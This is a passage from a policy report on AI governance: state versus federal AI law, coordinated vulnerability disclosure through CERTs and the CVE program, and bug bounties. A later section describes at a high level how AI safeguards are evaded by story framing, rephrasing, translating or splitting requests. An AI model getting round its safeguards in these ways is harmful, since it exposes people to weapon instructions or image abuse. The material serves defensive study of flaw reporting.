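The House tried this last approach in 2025, with a clause in a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI models for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said that Congress "has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*.

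In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers excessive. It directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and other agencies to use federal funding to pressure states. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, and an agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order on these grounds.

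The White House then asked Congress to act. Its March 2026 framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers, and would decide how their own agencies use AI.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still regulate its use. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks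 and undergo audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general would enforce the federal transparency standards. The powers of the federal AI centre that would oversee the scheme would also end after three years.

### The case for one national standard

A company that sells one model nationwide may have to follow 50 sets of definitions, disclosures and deadlines, and small firms can least afford the lawyers. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that the executive order relies on this argument, with particular concern for start-ups. Frazier, in testimony to a House subcommittee, adds that "parochial, unneighborly" state laws could slow AI development across the country. A state that restricts how developers train a model affects users in other states, who had no vote on it.

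Bullock opposes the draft as written but argues for federal action because effective audits need detailed rules on conflicts of interest, licences and minimum standards, which federal agencies have decades of experience writing. In Bullock's view, if auditors compete for the companies that pay them, the most lenient may win the business, and Illinois has little capacity to prevent this. Bullock also argues that without a federal statute the executive branch will keep improvising, as it did with the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

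Critics also object to the way states copy one another. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that the worst of more than 1,500 state AI bills are spreading and that politicians already regret some of them. Colorado's retreat supports this point, as does the use of model bills, which Public Citizen and the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council both supply to legislators. When 30 states adopt versions of one template, their agreement is weaker evidence of good judgment than 30 separate decisions would be.

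### The case for leaving the states free

Defenders of state laws see the same copying as a reason not to preempt them. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examined state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that Congress could use as a template. Zhang argues that patchworks tend to converge because companies adopt the strictest workable standard everywhere, as carmakers did with California's emission rules, but concedes that decentralisation raises compliance costs, especially for smaller firms.

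The argument that a patchwork of state laws raises companies' costs is weak for frontier AI, because the three state laws share most of their text and New York's $500 million threshold excludes start-ups. It is stronger for election deepfakes, where state laws do differ, as Texas and Colorado illustrate. Zhang expects companies to harmonise their practices across jurisdictions, but xAI restricted Grok's image tool only where the images were illegal.

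A second argument for state laws is that they allow experiment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes states as laboratories trying out different approaches. But an experiment is useful only if somebody measures the result, and the trackers do not show which kind of deepfake law reduced the number of fake images. So far the states have mostly tested which laws legislatures will pass and courts will uphold.

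The argument that states act faster has better evidence. States criminalised sexual deepfakes years before Congress, which still has not passed a law on election deepfakes. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft bill would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling" and keep states from addressing new harms. But states are fast only compared with Congress. A federal agency with suitable powers can act within days, so a federal law that created such powers could allow a faster response than any legislature can provide. The draft bill, however, relies mostly on publication, reporting and audits.

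Much depends on how a court would read "specifically regulating". Bullock expects judges to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. The Supreme Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses and was therefore preempted. On this reading, a state rule on chatbots for children might be preempted if developers could comply only by changing how they train the model.

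Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law that bans building AI tools whose purpose is to generate illegal deepfakes or sexual images of children. It is one of the few state rules aimed at the tool instead of the user. He is more worried about laws that states have not yet written, because the preemption would last through 2029 and legislators cannot predict what models will do by then. He would accept a narrower trade, in which federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits replace only the state rules on those subjects.

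Such a trade would also fit Elinor Ostrom's police studies, which found that laboratories worked best when run by a few bodies and patrols when run by many. One federal agency would set the technical standards, which benefit from scale, and 50 attorneys general could enforce them. States could still legislate on new harms that the federal standards did not cover.

### After the midterm elections

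Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would cover developers based on how much they spend on AI research. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, described it as a uniform standard in place of a 50-state patchwork. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee the same day and lists no later action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

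On 24 September the attorneys general of 23 states asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" for AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026). They said they were already trying to hold AI labs accountable under state law but that federal oversight was urgently needed. They did not offer to give up their own powers, and wanting federal rules is compatible with opposing preemption.

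In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. With a few results outstanding, WilmerHale counted Democratic leads of 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, and Democratic wins in a majority of the governors' races. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that any bill must still survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on those figures Democrats would need at least 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate. Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of state laws will continue, but thinks a federal standard is possible.

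WilmerHale predicts a sharp increase in lawmaking at the state and federal levels. Most state legislatures, like the new Congress, convene in January. At the median pace of the recent election-deepfake laws, a state bill introduced that month could become law by May.

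## CERTs and the coordinated disclosure of flaws

A computer emergency response team (CERT) can start work on a software flaw the day somebody reports it, without waiting for a legislature, but it usually cannot force anyone to repair it. CERTs have nonetheless coordinated responses to security flaws since 1988, and researchers and officials now apply their methods to faults in AI systems.

### The Morris worm and the first CERT

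On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. It exploited flaws in common network software and guessed weak passwords. Morris had written a check to keep the worm from infecting the same computer repeatedly, but he let the worm ignore the check one time in seven. Copies accumulated until the machines became unusable. A rough estimate at the time was that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

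Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analyzed the worm and had repairs ready within about a day. They didn't need anyone in charge for a best-shot task like this. Distributing the repairs went much worse, because many administrators had disconnected their computers from the network to protect them and so never received the messages explaining what to do.

Later that month the research agency of the US Defense Department asked Carnegie Mellon University to set up a permanent point of contact, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Its staff would take reports, find people who could make repairs and warn everyone else. Governments and companies elsewhere founded similar teams, and in 1990 they formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Many independent people still did the detection and repair, while one office handled the messages between them. Elinor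 Ostrom found a similar arrangement in policing, where many patrol departments did well with a few shared laboratories and radio rooms.

### One flaw from report to repair

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a compression library that forty commercial products contain. An attacker could use a specially made file to take control of any computer that opens it with the library. The researcher could write to the volunteers who maintain the library. If they don't answer, or if she doesn't know which products are affected, she can report the flaw to CERT/CC through its online platform, VINCE.

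CERT/CC first checks that the flaw is real and that no one has already reported it. It then looks for every maker whose product contains the library and gives each one the details in confidence. Finding the makers can be the hardest part, because few companies document the open-source code inside their products. After a flaw was discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a free logging tool, officials and companies needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

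CERT/CC's standard policy is to disclose a flaw 45 days after its first attempt to contact the maker, whether or not a repair exists. It may disclose earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard that many products share. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in other companies' products, allows 90 days. During this time the makers write and test their patches. They try to release them on the same day, since the first patch to appear can reveal the flaw in the other makers' products.

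On the agreed day, the makers release the patches and CERT/CC publishes a description of the flaw, which also receives a public identifier so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. Attackers then try to exploit the flaw before customers install the patch. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust, which an AI agent had found without human direction. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers using it within four days of publication and five more groups within a week. Attackers can use AI tools to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch repaired, so withholding the technical details protects customers less than it once did.

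### The power to publish

Each maker decides whether and how to repair its product, and each customer decides whether to install the patch. CERT/CC controls only its own announcement. But the prospect of that announcement puts pressure on a slow maker, because its customers will learn that their systems are exposed and that the maker has known for weeks.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw puts pressure on its maker but also informs attackers. If CERT/CC extended its deadline whenever a maker asked, makers could ignore it. Refusing every extension would sometimes expose people whose supplier was working in good faith on a difficult repair. A fixed period with a few stated exceptions makes the threat of publication believable and avoids negotiating over each flaw.

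National agencies may also have powers over their own governments. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors much of this system, can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws by a set date. These directives generally do not bind private companies, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

### Does publication speed up repairs?

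Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publishing flaws puts pressure on software makers. They combined 2001–2003 records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website where researchers often posted flaws without waiting for the maker. Some flaws became public before a patch existed, while others stayed secret until the maker released one.

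The study used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a maker releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't already. Publishing a flaw multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. For example, raising the daily chance from 1 percent to 2.4 percent would cut the average wait for a patch from 100 days to about 42. The conference version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that immediate publication brings a patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers of open-source software released patches sooner than other makers, and severe flaws got patches sooner than minor ones.

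Makers also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC's closer contacts with companies and the value of its analysis might explain this. If so, a trusted coordinator can speed up repairs without the power to order them. But CERT/CC did not choose its cases at random, and it may have taken on flaws that makers would have fixed quickly anyway.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reanalyses the data the researchers released. In the raw figures, publicly known flaws stayed unpatched for longer than those only the maker knew about. The post suggests that this is because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fix dangerous flaws first. It tries to separate these effects with its own model and concludes that makers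 take 35 percent longer to fix privately reported flaws, with a difference of about 90 percent for minor flaws and 13 percent for severe ones. A later version of the model put the average at 63 percent.

The model's published output does not fit this conclusion well. In a model of this type, a positive coefficient normally means that the event, here the release of a patch, happens sooner. The coefficients for severity and open-source software are positive, and both go with faster patches in the original study. Read the same way, the positive coefficient for private reporting suggests that privately reported flaws were patched sooner on average, as in the raw figures. For a flaw of average severity, however, the coefficients imply that private reporting led to faster patches in 2001 and 2002 but slower ones in 2003. Shape of Code calls the model's fit very poor, so the model neither confirms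 nor refutes the original finding. The answer depends heavily on how the analyst allows for severity and year, which is a good reason not to treat 29 days as a precise figure.

Even if immediate publication reliably brought a patch 29 days sooner, whether it was the better policy would depend on how likely attackers were to know of the flaw already. Suppose a maker would need 60 days to repair a flaw in private and 31 days after immediate publication. Publishing at once leaves customers exposed for all 31 days. Under a 45-day deadline, they are exposed for only the last 15 days of the repair if attackers did not already know of the flaw, and for all 60 if they did. The two policies leave customers exposed for the same average time when the chance that attackers already know is about 36 percent, because 15 + 0.36 × 45 is roughly 31. Above that chance, immediate publication is better. This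 simple comparison assumes that attackers strike as soon as they learn of a flaw and that customers can only wait for the patch. It supports CERT/CC's exception for flaws that attackers are already using.

### A shared numbering system

Before 1999, two security companies could give the same flaw different names, so customers might not realise that two warnings concerned the same problem. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program solved this by giving each publicly known flaw a single identifier. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, operates the program. Several hundred companies, CERTs and research groups can issue identifiers for flaws in their own products or specialist areas. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then adds details, such as severity scores, in its National Vulnerability Database.

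The program therefore has many issuers but has had only one funder, the US government. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last minute. Members of the program's board had meanwhile announced a new nonprofit that could take over the work, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025). The uncertainty lasted about a day, and existing identifiers would have survived a lapse. But the hundreds of independent issuers all depend on the same central records, and could have done little to keep the numbering consistent without them.

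In March 2026, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and removed the expiry date that had caused the panic. The program also appeared to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. Three months later, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill.

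These steps make American funding more secure but leave the program with one funder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* argues that the program is a global public good and needs money and staff from other countries too, under a more inclusive governing body. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, argues that his own agency should lead the program. Several funders would protect the program against one government's budget decisions, but if they quarrelled and set up rival catalogues, one flaw might again have several names.

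In a white paper published on 23 September 2026, CISA set out its plans for the program's governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of its records. CISA acknowledged that faster discovery can expose gaps in coordination and accountability, especially when the quality of submissions is uneven. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sympathetic but unconvinced. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, objected that a growing share of records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Without one, a customer's tools cannot automatically match a new flaw to the programs installed on its computers, so the customer may miss a warning that arrives on time. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of its proposed indicators of success but does not publish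 the figures.

The program has also begun to tighten its rules. Some issuers put several distinct flaws under one number, which makes it harder to tell whether a customer has repaired all of them. At its September meeting, the board prepared to make the advice against this mandatory, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). It also asked for escalating sanctions for issuers that break the rules, from a notice to possible removal from the program. A distributed network can thus have some power over its members, because an issuer removed from the program can no longer number its own flaws.

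### The surge of 2026

The CVE program passed 100,000 new identifiers for the year by 18 November 2026 (Abdullahi 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). That is more than 300 a day and more than double the previous year's figure, according to Jørgenrud (2026), *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert*, in the Norwegian publication Digi. Forecasts were repeatedly too low. In February FIRST expected 59,427 identifiers for the whole year, and in June it raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). By mid-September the program had already published more than 67,000, and experts were projecting 96,000 (O'Flaherty 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*).

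FIRST's researchers attribute the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to a broad decline in software quality. AI tools that search code account for part of the rise. Another part comes from the program's policy of letting more organisations issue identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks. The rise in identifiers therefore overstates the growth in danger.

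Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4 percent of the number of new identifiers, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. Attackers exploited flaws found with AI tools at about the same rate, 14 of 1,061. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that roughly 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, a number that stayed steady while the number of identifiers multiplied.

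A flaw that attackers never exploit is still real, and they may have ignored it because customers had already installed the patch. Some attacks also go unnoticed, so 1.4 percent is a minimum. CyberScoop (2026) reports that attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner, with VulnCheck's average time from publication to exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google Cloud's average of minus seven days, cited in the first section, is not comparable because it counts from the patch's release and covers a different set of flaws. Google counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, more than the 127 it recorded in all of 2025.

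AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to repairing them. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use one of its strongest models to search for flaws. Only 126 had led to published identifiers, and attackers had used one, according to VulnCheck. Some of the rest may be duplicates, mistakes or flaws still awaiting a patch. Microsoft's monthly update for July repaired 622 flaws, three times the record set in June, and each customer has to test and install such updates. In the response-time formula, AI has made t(detect) much shorter, but t(act) and t(spread) still depend mostly on people.

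The central bodies responded by ranking flaws by urgency. Since 15 April 2026 NIST has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to use, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. It aims to process those known to be used by attackers within one business day. CISA directed federal agencies in BOD 26-04 to rank flaws by real-world risk, and it stopped issuing its weekly bulletin of new flaws on 28 September, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*. Such rankings greatly reduce unnecessary urgent work, but those that depend on evidence of attacks cannot protect the first victim.

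Patching in a hurry causes new errors. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a first repair in December 2021 and needed three more versions in less than three weeks, because the early ones left problems unfixed or created new ones. The most damaging example of this risk was an update to detect new kinds of attack, rather than a patch for a flaw, which the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers on 19 July 2024. The faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to restore many of the machines by hand.

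The CrowdStrike failure was so large because one company could change millions of computers at once, which also lets it stop attacks quickly. Sending an update to a small group of customers first would limit the damage if the update is faulty, but delay everyone else's protection by a few hours. Given the harm a faulty update can do, a software maker should shorten this trial only when attackers are already using the flaw. There seems to be no public count of how often hurried patches cause outages, so nobody can say how much more cautious makers should be.

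### From network to hub

The US government has tried twice to add a central body for AI-related security information, with different results. In July 2025 the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the centers that banks and hospitals use to exchange warnings. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that in February 2026 the design was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options, and that Andersen knew of no launch date. Officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and how to avoid duplicating what companies already did for themselves.

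The Gold Eagle clearinghouse came together much faster. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House presented it in July. According to CyberScoop, the Treasury Department manages it with contributions from CISA, the Pentagon, companies and open-source developers, while Wiley Rein describes the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. It was probably faster largely because Gold Eagle works inside an existing system, VINCE, whereas the information-sharing centre needed agreement on a new organisation.

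A company or researcher who finds flaws with AI submits them in bulk to Gold Eagle, which checks whether they are real, removes duplicates and decides which need attention first. It then passes the confirmed flaws to makers through VINCE and helps to distribute patches. Its managers also intend to coordinate who scans which software, and to look for flaws themselves with models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Flaws that people find by traditional means still go directly to VINCE, and reports of actual attacks go elsewhere. In September CISA announced VINCE-NT, a more automated successor to VINCE (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

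Removing duplicate reports may be Gold Eagle's most useful function. Companies that scan the same open-source code with the same few models are likely to find many of the same flaws, and the volunteers who maintain the code would otherwise have to identify the duplicates themselves. The models will also tend to miss the same flaws, which a hub cannot correct.

No published results show whether the hub speeds up repairs. At the launch, officials said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports and setting priorities for patches, but CyberScoop's account contains no figures. Useful figures would include the share of reports that proved valid and the time from report to installed patch, compared with flaws that went through VINCE in the ordinary way.

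Participation is voluntary, and companies have reasons to withhold information. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said the government had given little detail about how it would protect firms that report. Companies might be most reluctant to report flaws they have not yet repaired, which are the most important ones for early warning. Barney cited the attack on the software firm SolarWinds as a lesson. The US securities regulator later sued the company and its security chief over what they had told investors, and eventually dropped the case.

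The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share information about threats. But Wiley Rein warned on 3 September that the act was due to expire at the end of that month, and advised companies to seek protection in contracts if it did. The Pentagon's role might also worry firms, especially foreign ones, because armed forces and intelligence agencies use unrepaired flaws for their own operations. In 2017 criminals and hostile states used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and the resulting WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals in Britain. A clearinghouse holding details of unrepaired flaws would be a similarly valuable target.

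Other organisations are building their own channels. California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program in August 2026, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, is using AI to secure important software. These efforts could duplicate one another, but a company that distrusts a federal clearinghouse may be willing to work with a foundation. Small bodies such as town governments probably have the most to gain from a central service, since few of them could find or assess flaws on their own.

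### Whether the model fits AI flaws

Much of the software around an AI model is ordinary code. VulnCheck found attackers exploiting tools for building models, gateways that connect companies to models, and software that lets AI agents carry out tasks. The makers can patch these products, the CVE program can number their flaws, and a CERT can coordinate the response as it would for any other program. But no existing institution handles faults in a model's behavior the way CERTs handle software flaws. For example, a model might explain how to make a weapon when somebody phrases the request as a story.

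*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, CERT/CC and CISA. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Some posted their discoveries on social media instead.

The table lists the 12 systems. "Shares" means the operator coordinates with other organisations in some way. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that run reporting programs for others, and some of these programs pay for valid reports.

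| System | AI systems covered | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Its own | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Google | Its own | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | Yes |
| OpenAI (content form) | Its own | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Its own | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 | Yes |
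| CISA | Any | Security incidents | No | 18–20 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | All incidents | No | 15 | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards | No | 6 | No |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | No | 9 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | All three | Yes | 7 | No |
| AIAAIC | Any | All three | No | 9 | No |
| OECD | Any | All three | No | 7 | Yes |

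A researcher who finds a phrase that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company. Eight of the 12 operators share information in some way, but recipients do not pass reports on by default. By contrast, in the earlier example of the compression library, one report to CERT/CC could reach all forty makers. AI developers may also see little benefit in telling their competitors about a weakness that embarrasses them all.

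A long reporting form can discourage people from reporting flaws, but a short one can produce vague reports that take time to resolve. MITRE's form has 53 fields, counting optional ones, and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act. In response, Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source form that requires six fields and shows others only where they apply. Reporters can choose to send one submission to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. CERT/CC, MITRE and the AI platform Hugging Face helped build it. The form would serve as a hub for messages, as CERT/CC did in 1988, and leave decisions to developers.

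Even with better reporting forms, a model's behaviour is harder to repair than code. The first difficulty is reproducing the fault, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, whereas a given file either takes control of a computer under stated conditions or fails to. Developers also need to know which model was involved and how the user reached it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. A safeguard may be present on one of these routes and missing on another. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the details to an open text box.

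The developer must then find something to change. An engineer who repairs the compression library can identify the faulty lines and rewrite them. A language model's behaviour arises from billions of numerical settings that training adjusted together, and none of them corresponds to a particular bad answer. Developers can train the model further, but this may alter its other behaviour. They can also place a filter in front of it, but this may block legitimate requests. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5, for example, blocked harmless programming requests along with the reported technique. A software patch can break things too, but a good one usually leaves legitimate users unaffected.

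It is also hard to tell when a model has been fully repaired. Engineers can test the patched library with the malicious file and examine the code for related mistakes, but somebody may still get the same harmful answer from a repaired model by rephrasing the request (as Grok's users did), translating it or spreading it over several messages. The CVE program's rule of one identifier per flaw would be hard to apply to models, because there is no obvious point at which a reworded request becomes a new flaw.

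AI developers that run models on their own servers have an advantage over other software makers, because a new filter protects every user as soon as the developer switches it on. Customers do not have to install anything, which removes the slowest part of coordinated disclosure, except for open-weight models.

The threat of publication may also work less well. When CERT/CC announces a flaw in the compression library, it helps the people at risk, because customers can stop using the library until a patch arrives. If a researcher publishes a phrase that makes an image generator undress strangers, the people in the photographs can do nothing to protect themselves, while anyone who reads the phrase can use it immediately. A coordinator could still put pressure on a slow developer by announcing that an unrepaired flaw exists and how serious it is, without publishing the phrase. That would work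 only if the public trusted its judgment of severity, and no agreed scale exists. The dispute over the danger of Fable 5's weakness shows how much such judgments can differ.

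## Bug bounties

A company that runs a bug bounty pays people to look for flaws, whereas CERTs mostly wait for people to report them. *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015), an industry report, defines the arrangement as a cooperative relationship in which researchers earn rewards "without the risk of prosecution". Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2026). In 2026, AI tools made reports so easy to write that several programs stopped paying for them or accepting them.

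### From scope to payment

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. It also offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. This promise serves as permission to test the company's systems, since testing someone else's system without permission can be a crime. It binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who strays from the company's server onto a supplier's has no protection there.

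The researcher submits a report, often through a platform such as HackerOne. In triage, staff check whether the flaw is real, new and within the program's scope, and how serious it is. Engineers then repair it and the company pays the researcher, though the order can vary. The company usually pays only the first person to report a flaw. The Internet Bug Bounty (2026), a fund that rewards reports of flaws in open-source software, paid only after the volunteers who maintain the software had repaired the flaw and published a notice. It gave 80 percent of each reward to the finder and 20 percent to the project.

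Finding a flaw is a best-shot task, so a bounty lowers the chance of a miss by adding searchers, but the company still judges the reports. In the earlier example, ten researchers had an 11 percent chance of all missing a flaw. If the company also wrongly rejects one valid report in ten, the overall miss rate is about 20 percent. With fifty researchers, somebody almost certainly finds the flaw, but the overall miss rate is still 10 percent, assuming the company would reject the same flaw whoever reported it.

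Extra reports can also slow the response. If reports arrive at random and vary in difficulty, a standard queueing model gives the average time from arrival to verdict:

Average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a team can judge ten reports a week, the average time from a report's arrival to its judgment is 1.4 days when five arrive each week and a week when nine arrive. At ten or more, the backlog grows without limit. Genuine reports wait in the same queue as false ones unless someone can quickly tell them apart.

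A researcher who searches for bugs and finds nothing loses their own time, but most of the burden of a false report falls on the people who must disprove it. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes this burden for curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

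### What the early studies measured

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for two web browsers.

| | Google Chrome | Mozilla Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards paid | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

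Chrome's bug bounty program usually paid little but occasionally a lot, while Firefox's paid a fixed amount. Each cost about $190,000 a year, but Chrome's bought more than two and a half times as many reports. Finifter and colleagues judged that both compared well with hiring full-time researchers, and SecurityWeek reported their estimate that bounties were between two and several hundred times more cost-effective. Few participants could have lived on the rewards, since the typical recipient earned only one.

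These sums cover rewards but not the time staff spent sorting reports. They are also a poor measure of how many attacks the bounties prevented. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that a report's value depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts repaired it.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied why bug bounty programs need new researchers. Using dated reward records from 35 public programs on HackerOne, they found that the number of flaws discovered rose with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so doubling the researchers went with about 2.14 times as many flaws.

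They then estimated a researcher's expected payoff from each further find as P × R, where P is the chance of reaching the kth find and R is the total reward by then. Within one program, R grew as k^1.40 but P shrank as k^−1.85, so the payoff fell as k^−0.45. By this measure, the tenth find was worth about 35 percent as much as the first. Across all programs together, the payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19, which gave researchers a reason to switch programs once they had found what their particular skills could reveal.

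Discoveries were also most frequent just after a program's launch. When the time since launch increased tenfold, the rate fell to about 40 percent of its earlier level. In the study's simplest model, each new program opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at every existing one. Maillart and colleagues recommend spending more on recruiting newcomers than on keeping past winners, and drawing attention to major software updates, which create new flaws.

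The data probably exaggerate the value of a larger crowd. They come from rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. Popular software may also both attract more researchers and contain more flaws. Skill was highly concentrated at curl, where the program had made 69 payments to 27 people by late 2024, including 25 to one person.

Higher rewards can attract new researchers and redirect the attention of veterans. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that Google received more high-value reports after it sharply raised its rewards in July 2024, some from veterans and some from strong newcomers.

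### When reports became cheap

A person who cares only about money submits a report when p × R > c, where p is the chance that the report is valid, R is the reward and c is the cost of preparing it. Curl's average reward was about $1,220, so a report with a 5 percent chance of being valid was worth about $61 to its sender. That is poor pay for a day's work, but it is more than the cost of pasting a chatbot's answer into a form.

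The time recipients spent on false reports rose at the same time. When 15 percent of reports are genuine, a team reads fewer than six false ones for each real flaw, which would take between 8 and 68 hours at curl's rate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. At 5 percent, it reads 19 false ones, which would take between 28 and 228 hours. The lower figures are more realistic, since Stenberg says the worst reports take only minutes to dismiss. Most of the trouble comes from long, well-written false reports, which AI tools are good at producing.

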